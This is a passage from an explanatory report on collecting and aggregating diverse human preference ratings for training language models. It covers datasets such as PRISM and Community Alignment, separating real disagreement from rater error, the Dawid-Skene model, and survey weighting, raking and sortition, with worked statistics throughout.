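| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Participants' own | Slider, 1–100 | 1 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence |
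| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Supplied and own | Best of four | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics |
| Pluralis | Small pools in six Asia-Pacific locales | Local experts' questions with images | Safety and appropriateness, with severity from 1 to 5 | 3 | Varies by locale |

The education entry for DICES-990 comes from *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data to test how well language models simulate people. DICES and Pluralis contain judgments of single responses, which a developer would have to convert to get preference labels.

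### Why several people must judge the same item

Suppose group A gives an average rating of 70 and group B gives 60. Group B may be stricter, or it may have asked about subjects that chatbots handle badly. To see why the ratings alone can't settle this, write the score that person $i$ gives to item $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = g_i + q_j + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the usual generosity of the person's group, $q_j$ is the quality of the item and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If each item has only one rater, an analyst can add 10 to group B's generosity, subtract 10 from the quality of every item that group B rated, and fit the data exactly as well. If members of both groups rate the same item, $q_j$ cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other, and only the difference between the people remains.

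PRISM has this problem because different groups raise different subjects. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and participants from the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region. As a partial remedy, Kirk and colleagues looked for clusters of nearly identical prompts, and 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People still differed in their ratings within such clusters, though they were usually rating different responses.

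Community Alignment has the overlap that PRISM lacks, but on milder subjects. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and misinformation, among other topics. Neither dataset therefore has the data that would best show how groups divide on contested questions, although OpenAI's collective-alignment rankings provide some of it.

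Ten people per prompt is also too few to compare groups on that prompt. With five people from each of two groups and opinion near 50/50, the standard error of the difference between their shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5} + \frac{0.25}{5}} \approx 0.32$$

or 32 percentage points. An analyst has to combine many prompts before a group difference of ordinary size becomes visible.

### Between groups and within them

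Even when groups differ widely, there can be much more disagreement within them than between them. Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses X and Y, and 70% of one group and 50% of the other prefer X, so 60% prefer X overall. If preferring X counts as 1 and preferring Y as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance between the groups is the average squared distance of their shares from 0.6, which is 0.01. The 20-point gap therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is within the groups.

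The largest study of this kind had similar results. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. The samples matched each country's adults on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel ideas or for help talking to a parent. The responses differed along two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

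Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but they didn't here. The spread of preferences looked much the same in all five countries, and each had many people on both sides of each dimension. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday topics, whereas the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride. That seems plausible, and if so, the result may not hold for political questions.

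In DICES-350, which racial group agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a reliability measure, while white raters had the largest share choosing their group's most common answer and multiracial raters had the smallest. The measures may differ because reliability measures discount agreement expected by chance, so a group that calls nearly everything safe would score high on the second measure but low on the first.

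The clearest divide in DICES-350 is between safety experts and the public. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe for 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened for only 4%. Replacing expert labels with majority votes would therefore make the dataset much more permissive.

Agreement within a country also varies widely in Pluralis. Parrish and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. These figures are weak evidence about whole countries, because three volunteers supplied all the judgments for Bangladesh. In Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may be the cause, but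 the raters also differed, since a vendor recruited those for the English prompts and the researchers rated the Korean ones themselves.

The survey that PRISM participants filled in before their conversations suggests that people broadly agree that an AI system's answers should be correct but disagree about whether they should reflect the user's own values. Participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

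Preferences between models also shifted with region and subject. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the US, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Another small model, Zephyr, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. No model had majority support, and even the one that US participants chose most often would win only 45% of the time against three random rivals.

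### When attributes are combined

A difference between age groups might be due to religion or education, so Kirk and colleagues ran a regression for each topic that included gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and conversation type together. Some effects remained: 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. These regressions cover what people talk about, not which responses they prefer.

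For judgments, the best evidence comes from hate speech and toxicity labels, where researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) grouped raters by one attribute at a time and found that these groups predicted labels no better than random groups. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses the same toxicity data and a hate speech dataset, but combines attributes including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. It scores predictions with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every hateful label with no false positives.

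| Model for hate speech | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 |
| Text only, with a separate output for each rater | 0.608 |
| Text and combined attributes, simple version | 0.687 |
| Text and combined attributes, their method | 0.725 |

The gain from attributes is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The first model was not trained on individual labels, and the second had to learn each rater's habits from about 20 labels or fewer. A fairer baseline would be one text-only model trained on everyone's individual labels. Nearly all the raters in the test data also appear in the training data, and a combination of seven attributes can be unique to one person, so the model that uses attributes may have learned some individuals' habits along with those of their groups.

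Recruitment can also create an apparent group difference. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on Community Alignment did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from other participants in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people, so the effects of education and recruitment wave are almost impossible to separate.

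### When every response has the same outlook

All of these comparisons depend on which responses people are given to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 language models released by early 2025 and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Most participants (59%) were more traditional than any of the models, more concerned with survival values, or both.

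The 41% figure is rough. Each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension, and the main analysis leaves out choices of a default response from Meta's Llama 3.3. US participants chose the default 61% of the time, so a typical US score rests on about three choices, while a model's score averages about 21 prompts. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance. The default's popularity also suggests many people were happy with it. When Zhang and colleagues put those choices back in, people's preferences shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. The mismatch on traditional values is therefore the firmer finding, since chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

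Training data can capture a preference for different values only if people see responses that express them. Preference datasets usually draw a few responses independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Among sets of four responses drawn this way, only 15% included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. More randomness didn't reliably increase the variety of values, because it changes the wording more than the outlook.

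If no response in the dataset expresses a traditional outlook, no later step can recover a preference for one. Suppose a response's true score includes a term $w\,v(y)$, where $v(y)$ is 1 if the response has a traditional outlook and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is how much people value that outlook. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, which contains

$$w\,\big(v(y_1) - v(y_2)\big)$$

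If neither response is traditional, this is zero for any $w$, so the labels fit a large positive $w$ and a large negative $w$ equally well. Soft labels, intensity ratings and weights don't help, because they all apply to the same pairs.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They use a single prompt that asks a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. With independent sampling, if each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional response with probability $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$, and reaching 60% takes 23 responses.

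To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label the response closest to a chosen value as preferred. They then trained models on these labels and had GPT-4o judge whether the new responses fitted the value better than the original model's. These are the results for Llama 3.3 after DPO; 50% means no change.

| Target value | Independent draws from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Negatively correlated sampling |
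|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

Adding 20 more models barely helped, but changing how a single model wrote its responses helped a lot. The first two methods failed even though the labels came from one consistent judge, which should be easier to learn from than a divided public, so their failure is strong evidence against them. Zhang and colleagues consider their own method's success weaker evidence because they tested only two dimensions of value. The method also relies on one model to supply the "diverse values", so outlooks that the model rarely includes will still be missing.

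### Country, small cells and privacy

Country is a poor stand-in for culture, partly because the participants are unusual for their country. In the full Community Alignment sample, 69% of Indian participants were men, 74% were aged 18 to 34 and about 82% had completed a post-secondary education. All participants needed some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Singapore, where they recruited Malay and Tamil raters but no group from the Chinese majority.

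Finer categories would describe people better but leave fewer of them in each group. DICES-350 has 25 white and 23 Black raters after removals, so for a single conversation on which each group splits about evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 28 percentage points. Averaging over 350 conversations reduces the noise from individual judgments, but not the error from sampling so few people. Dividing all 104 raters by race, age and gender gives 30 groups with an average of 3.5 people each.

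In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) wanted to model toxicity labels using both the rater's group and the group a comment targets, but many combinations held only about 1% of the data. They trained one component for each rater group and one for each target group, then added their outputs. With 5 rater groups and 8 target groups, this takes 13 components, compared with 40 if each combination had its own, and each component learns from more data.

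The method needs only the rater's group. Gupta and colleagues also present this as a privacy advantage, since other approaches use detailed records of individuals. PRISM, for example, includes participants' profiles alongside their conversations about religion, relationships and politics. Kirk and colleagues accept that privacy risks remain, even though they use pseudonyms and forbid attempts to identify participants. For Pluralis, the teams in Taiwan and Bangladesh decided not to collect detailed demographic data. Bangladesh had three volunteers, so even age and religion could have identified someone, but without those details nobody can check whether the three disagreed along those lines.

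## How can real disagreement be told apart from mistakes?

The 40 participants who chose response Y in the earlier example all produced the same label, but they may have had different reasons. Some may have clicked the wrong button, thought the task was to pick the more persuasive answer, or taken the question about basic income as a request for a verdict. Others may have chosen Y because it was shorter, or because they think an AI should say which side the evidence favours. A few may have had no preference and picked at random.

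A developer should discard misclicks and rewrite instructions that participants misunderstood. An ambiguous question may call for a response that asks what the user means. The developer should keep disagreements that reflect differences in taste and values, because the consultation was meant to measure them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly call disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or errors, and signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. These causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

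Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted causes of disagreement in two preference datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody felt strongly. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively.

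"Diverging Preferences" concludes that most disagreement between raters comes from individual preferences, not rater error. Its categories of disagreement can't fully support this, because none of them covers mistakes by raters. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as made-up facts. If a rater misclicks on a pair where one response is much longer, the disagreement will probably be counted as one about length.

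### What one rating can't show

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a label as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true value for item $j$, $\beta_j$ is error due to the item's difficulty or ambiguity, $\rho_i$ is rater $i$'s stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion $t$ to the next, such as tiredness. For questions of value, the true value is allowed to differ between people. If each person rates each item only once, an unusual rating is equally consistent with a firm conviction and a passing lapse.

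Asking the same person again separates the two. If the 60/40 split comes from undecided people who each pick X six times in ten, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of them would change their answer in a second round. If it comes from firm preferences, nobody would. For cases in between, let $p_i$ be person $i$'s probability of choosing X, $\bar p$ the average probability and $s$ the share of people who change their answer. Then

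$$\text{Var}(p_i) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \frac{s}{2}$$

If 12% of labels change when people rate the same items again, inconsistent answers account for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.24. The remaining 0.18, or 75%, comes from stable differences between people. This estimate is too high if people repeat their earlier answers from memory, so the rounds should be some time apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using repeat ratings to find items that get inconsistent answers.

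A consistent answer can still be a mistake, since someone who misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. Written reasons can reveal this. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then checked their own explanations and each other's. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after the self-check, and 1.28 after the peer check. For questions of value, self-checks are the safer filter because peers may reject sincere reasons they disagree with. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings, so a developer could try a similar check on those.

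Patterns in a person's answers across items also help tell disagreement from mistakes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that one of the same four people chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. This could come from a habit of using the labels in a certain way, but not from random slips. A pattern is better evidence of a person's values if it depends on the subject, for example if someone rejects one-sided answers on tax, immigration and basic income but not on recipes.

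Attention checks catch careless people but not an attentive person's occasional slip. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed about a quarter of their recruits in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Their reasons included failing questions that told participants which option to select, finishing in under five minutes, and giving the same rating on every scale. The last rule is the riskiest, because someone could honestly be neutral about everything. A major advantage of these rules over the classical method is that they don't penalise people for disagreeing with others.

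### One true label per item

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classical method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates in patient records without knowing the true answers. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater's probability of giving any label depends only on the true label.

The software can start by treating the majority's labels as true. It estimates each rater's error rates from them, recalculates the labels with more weight on accurate raters, and repeats until the results settle. The probability that the true label $z$ is $k$ is

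$$P(z = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $y_j$ when $k$ is true.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three raters choose label 1, but the model gives that label a probability of only 11% because it is rare and the third rater is more accurate than the other two. This correction is sensible for the paper's task, identifying the meaning of a word in a sentence.

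The same correction can go badly wrong when people disagree about values. Suppose ten raters judge 100 responses. They all agree that 30 are safe and 30 are unsafe. On each of the other 40, the same seven raters say "safe" and the other three say "unsafe", all sincerely. The model treats the majority's labels as true, which makes 70 responses safe and 30 unsafe. The three dissenters appear to get 40 of the 70 safe responses wrong, an error rate of 57%, while the other seven appear to make no errors.

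Now suppose the three dissenters call a new response unsafe and one of the seven calls it safe. Using 1% for all other error rates, so that no probability is exactly zero, the two possibilities have these weights:

$$\text{safe: } 0.7 \times 0.99 \times 0.57^3 \approx 0.128 \qquad \text{unsafe: } 0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.003$$

The vote is three to one for "unsafe", but the model is 98% sure that the response is safe.

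Each dissenter matches the majority on 60 of the 100 responses. A careless rater who answered 80 of them at random would match it just as often, so a filter based on accuracy would remove both. To tell them apart, a developer can check whether these raters agree with each other. The dissenters agree on every response, while two careless raters would agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes the model so that each group of raters has its own true label. In a simulation of 150 raters, with 20% in a minority group, Dawid and Skene's model and similar ones got worse at recovering the minority's labels as the share of divisive items rose, while the new model recovered most labels for both groups.

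Small groups still need many raters per item. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and each item has five randomly chosen raters, 59% of items will have nobody from that group. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item. The model also assumes that all attentive members of a group give the same answer, so it treats people who disagree with their own group as careless. This is a serious weakness because much disagreement occurs within groups. On real ratings, the method improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

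### Hateful or only offensive?

Three raters labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that in 42.6% of disputed test posts, raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. They take this as a sign that people draw the line between the two in different places. But at least one rater called the post normal in the other 57.4%, which makes the figure less striking.

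The raters also highlighted the words that justified their label, which gives better evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both raters highlighted by the number that at least one highlighted. On posts at the hateful/offensive boundary, overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs chose different labels after highlighting exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of these disputes, though raters who understood the definition of "hateful" differently would produce the same pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post aren't enough to separate different thresholds from noise.

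Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each rater, averaged at the end. All three were right on 80 to 83% of undisputed posts but only 55 to 58% of disputed ones. They conclude that the problem has to be fixed when the labels are collected, for instance by using a graded scale of harm.

The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion. A prediction that matches the one dissenting rater counts as wrong, so a classifier that had learned the minority's view perfectly would score badly. The classifiers' confidence is more informative. When they got boundary posts wrong, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs. Keeping the disagreement therefore made them appropriately less certain about contested posts.

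### Does keeping every rating help?

Ali and colleagues tested this by training language models. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate five responses each on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings on five-point scales. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. An average of about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

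The groups differed as follows, after adjusting for the other demographic traits.

| Comparison | Rating | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black against white participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
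| Black against white participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, the model would predict that about 45% of men would agree. Raters also disagreed a lot within groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44.

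They then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the new responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. How the developers handled disagreement mattered more:

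| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | -0.242 |
| Average for each response | -0.229 |
| Majority vote | -0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | -0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | -0.039 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | -0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | -0.198 |

When the goal was to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised awareness by 0.084. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt relative to each other, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised awareness by only 0.029.

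Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. But the training sets probably differed in size. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping one label per response removes about two thirds of the labels. Keeping only unanimous ratings leaves roughly 260 responses. The two-point scale also had less data because it left out neutral ratings, and its ratings were converted from five-point answers rather than collected directly.

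The number of labels can't fully explain the results, since averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because three people choosing among five options often have no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Majority voting would then often amount to picking one rater at random, and the two methods did have similar results. Averaging would help even if all the disagreement were noise, because independent errors partly cancel out. The comparison is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but it doesn't show that the disagreement reflected people's values.

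Another limitation is that the study measured toxicity, not how well the model reflected the raters' views. If some participants thought a blunt response was fine, a model that never writes one gets a better score but doesn't reflect their view. GPT-4o-mini's 85% agreement with human experts on 50 responses doesn't show whether the model reflects the raters' views. A test of that would have new participants, including people from the minority, choose which model's responses they prefer.

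### When both responses are acceptable

Forcing people to choose can create disagreement where there is little conflict. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each prompt as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that most judges accepted. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

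Chua and colleagues attribute the multiple acceptable responses to Malaysia's different cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79% figure doesn't establish this. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgement were an independent draw with that probability, a response would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives, but the paper includes only a few.

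The participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements of a prompt, which a forced choice would have hidden. In 41% of prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so the winner depended on how ties were broken. A consultation can avoid these problems by asking both which response is better and whether each is acceptable. Suppose 60 people choose X and 40 choose Y. If 35 of those 40 would also accept X, they lose little if the model is trained on X, but if all 40 find X unacceptable, the conflict is serious.

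## How should participants be weighted when the sample does not match the public?

Suppose that 80 of the 100 participants in the earlier example have a university degree, compared with only 40% of the public. Graduates prefer response X by 56 to 24, and non-graduates prefer Y by 16 to 4, which adds up to 60 to 40 for X. Survey researchers correct this kind of mismatch by giving each participant a weight:

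$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

Each graduate gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each non-graduate gets 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer X | 56 | 4 | **60** |
| Prefer Y | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Prefer X, weighted | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Prefer Y, weighted | 12 | 48 | **60** |

The majority label changes from X to Y. The correction assumes that the 20 non-graduates who took part have similar views to those who didn't.

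### What weighting costs

Sixteen people now supply 48 of the 60 weighted votes for Y, so the result depends heavily on who those 16 happen to be. The effective sample size estimates how many people in a simple random sample would give an equally precise result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.5^2 + 20 \times 3^2} = 50$$

With 50 people instead of 100, the 95% margin of error around X's 40% grows from about 10 points to 14, so a majority for X is still possible. Zipf and Valliant (2025) warn in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* that this formula makes restrictive assumptions, including that opinions vary equally in every group. Using each group's actual split gives a margin of about 11 points, so a narrow majority for X is still possible.

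A developer can limit the loss of precision by capping large weights. Capping weights at 2 in this example raises the effective sample size to 64, but X's share moves from 40% back to 45%, so some of the original bias returns.

Having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives the factor by which weighting shrinks the effective sample size as $\sum q^2/p$, where $q$ is a group's share of the population and $p$ is its share of the sample. Here the factor is 2, and non-graduates account for 1.8 of it.

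They applied this to Global Dialogues, a survey on public attitudes to AI that recruits about 1,000 people per wave from 50 to 70 countries. When an average wave of 1,075 people is weighted to match the world by country, gender and age, its effective sample size is only 189. Unequal weights alone would reduce it to about 350, and the rest of the loss comes from excluding respondents who couldn't be matched to a population group. Weighting by country combined with urban or rural residence instead gives an effective sample size of about 96, because online surveys reach few rural people. Weighting can't make up for a group that has no participants.

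### Which public?

The developer also has to choose the population to match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its sample of AI users to match the population of AI users, not all adults. Matching all adults would give extra weight to users who resemble non-users in age and education, as if they shared non-users' views.

The same problem would arise in *Collective Constitutional AI*, which screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Weighting its participants to match all US adults would make older people who know the technology stand in for those who don't. People who never use a chatbot may still be affected by one, for example when an employer uses it to screen job applications, and a developer who wants their views has to recruit them.

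### Matching several attributes

Ideally, a developer would weight every combination of attributes separately, but this requires population figures for each combination and at least one participant in it. Raking needs only the population totals for each attribute. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) describes the procedure. It adjusts the weights to match the population on one attribute, then the next, and repeats until the weighted totals for all attributes are close to the population totals. This usually takes 3 to 10 rounds.

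Suppose the target population is 50% women and 40% graduates. The sample below is also 50% women, but it is 70% graduates.

| | Sample | After matching education | After matching gender again | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Women without | 10 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Men with a degree | 30 | 17.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Men without | 20 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 |

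Matching education reduces the share of women to 43%. Rematching gender then raises the share of graduates to 41.7%. The remaining rounds remove these errors.

The final totals are right for each attribute, but the combinations may still be wrong. If men and women in the population are equally likely to have a degree, women without one should make up 30% of the total, not 24.2%. Raking preserves the sample's relationship between gender and education, and women without degrees were especially scarce in the sample. If these women hold distinctive views, those views still have too little influence. Battaglia and colleagues suggest matching a combination directly when population figures exist for it and the sample includes enough people in it.

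Even perfect demographic weights can't correct for differences between people who take part and people in the same demographic group who don't. For example, people who volunteer to rate chatbots may like technology more than others of the same age and education, and weighting by those traits won't remove that difference. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls by Jang and others (2014), in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Pew Research Center describes two studies of opt-in online surveys in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it.

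### Three aims for weighting

Weights also determine how much influence each group has, and discussions of "representative" data often confuse three aims.

Under one person, one vote, each member of the public counts equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. Hadfield and Konya adopt this as the default for research that claims to reflect global views. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that groups should have proportional influence over the trained model itself. They object that standard methods can give all the influence to a group with barely more than half the population, and propose giving each group's favourite response a minimum probability that rises with the group's size.

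Giving each group equal say means a group of 10% counts as much as a group of 90%. Huang and colleagues did this when they selected principles by group-aware consensus, which ignores group size. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but the results depend heavily on how the groups are defined, since splitting one group in two would double its influence.

Extra protection gives more influence to groups that are small or especially affected by a decision, though not necessarily equal influence to all groups. Hadfield and Konya accept that a survey on adapting to climate change might reasonably give more weight to vulnerable countries. In AI training, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group. The main argument for this approach is that under proportional weighting, a group that makes up 2% of the public has almost no influence,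 even on questions that mostly concern its own members.

The choice of weights can reverse a label. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the public, and 60% of group A prefers X, compared with only 10% of group B.

| Aim | Influence of A and B | Weighted support for X | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 90% and 10% | 55% | X |
| Equal say for each group | 50% and 50% | 35% | Y |
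| Extra protection, with B's members counted three times | 75% and 25% | 47.5% | Y |

If groups A and B have equal say, each member of B has nine times as much influence as each member of A. Population statistics can't justify that choice, so someone has to defend it openly.

A developer can recruit extra people from a small group without giving that group extra influence. Hadfield and Konya suggest an alternative recruitment target in which each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For A and B, this gives 75% and 25%. A developer can recruit in those proportions to learn more about B's views, then use weights to reduce B's influence to 10%. Recruiting too few people from B and weighting them up would also give B 10% of the influence, but the estimate of B's views would be much less reliable.

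### Weighting labels in training

The simplest way to use weights in training is to multiply each participant's loss by their weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, instead duplicate the labels of underrepresented raters. In their simulation, the population had equal numbers of two types of people, one more likely to find a tweet offensive. That type supplied a third of the labels, so its weight was 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5, and the other type's weight was 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. Since 1.5 is twice 0.75, they included each label from the underrepresented type twice.

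For offensive language, a classifier trained on the copied labels predicted the share of people who would be offended about as well as one trained on a representative pool. Its accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly changed, so weighting may matter more when a developer keeps soft labels. A shift from 80% to 65% changes the soft label but not the majority label. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying labels didn't improve results overall.

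This was a favourable test because Eckman and colleagues created the imbalance by deleting labels at random. The remaining raters therefore resembled the missing ones, which may not be true in a real consultation. Copying a label adds no information, so two copies of one person's answer shouldn't count as evidence from two people.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

A developer can also select a smaller, representative group from the available raters. Organisers of citizens’ assemblies, in which members of the public meet to recommend policy, do this by lottery, a method called sortition. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) that organisers want a panel that matches the population but also want everyone to have the same chance of selection. These goals conflict because some groups volunteer more than others.

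Suppose 8 graduates and 2 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 4 that must have 2 of each. Both non-graduates are certain to get a place, while each graduate has a 25% chance, so a non-graduate is four times as likely to be chosen. If the population is split evenly between the two groups, survey weighting also gives each non-graduate four times the weight of a graduate.

With quotas on several attributes, many lotteries are possible. The algorithm LEXIMIN chooses the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then does the same for the second smallest, and so on. This protects volunteers from having almost no chance, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that LEXIMIN does not limit high chances, so people can improve their odds by misreporting their attributes. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making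 the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow.

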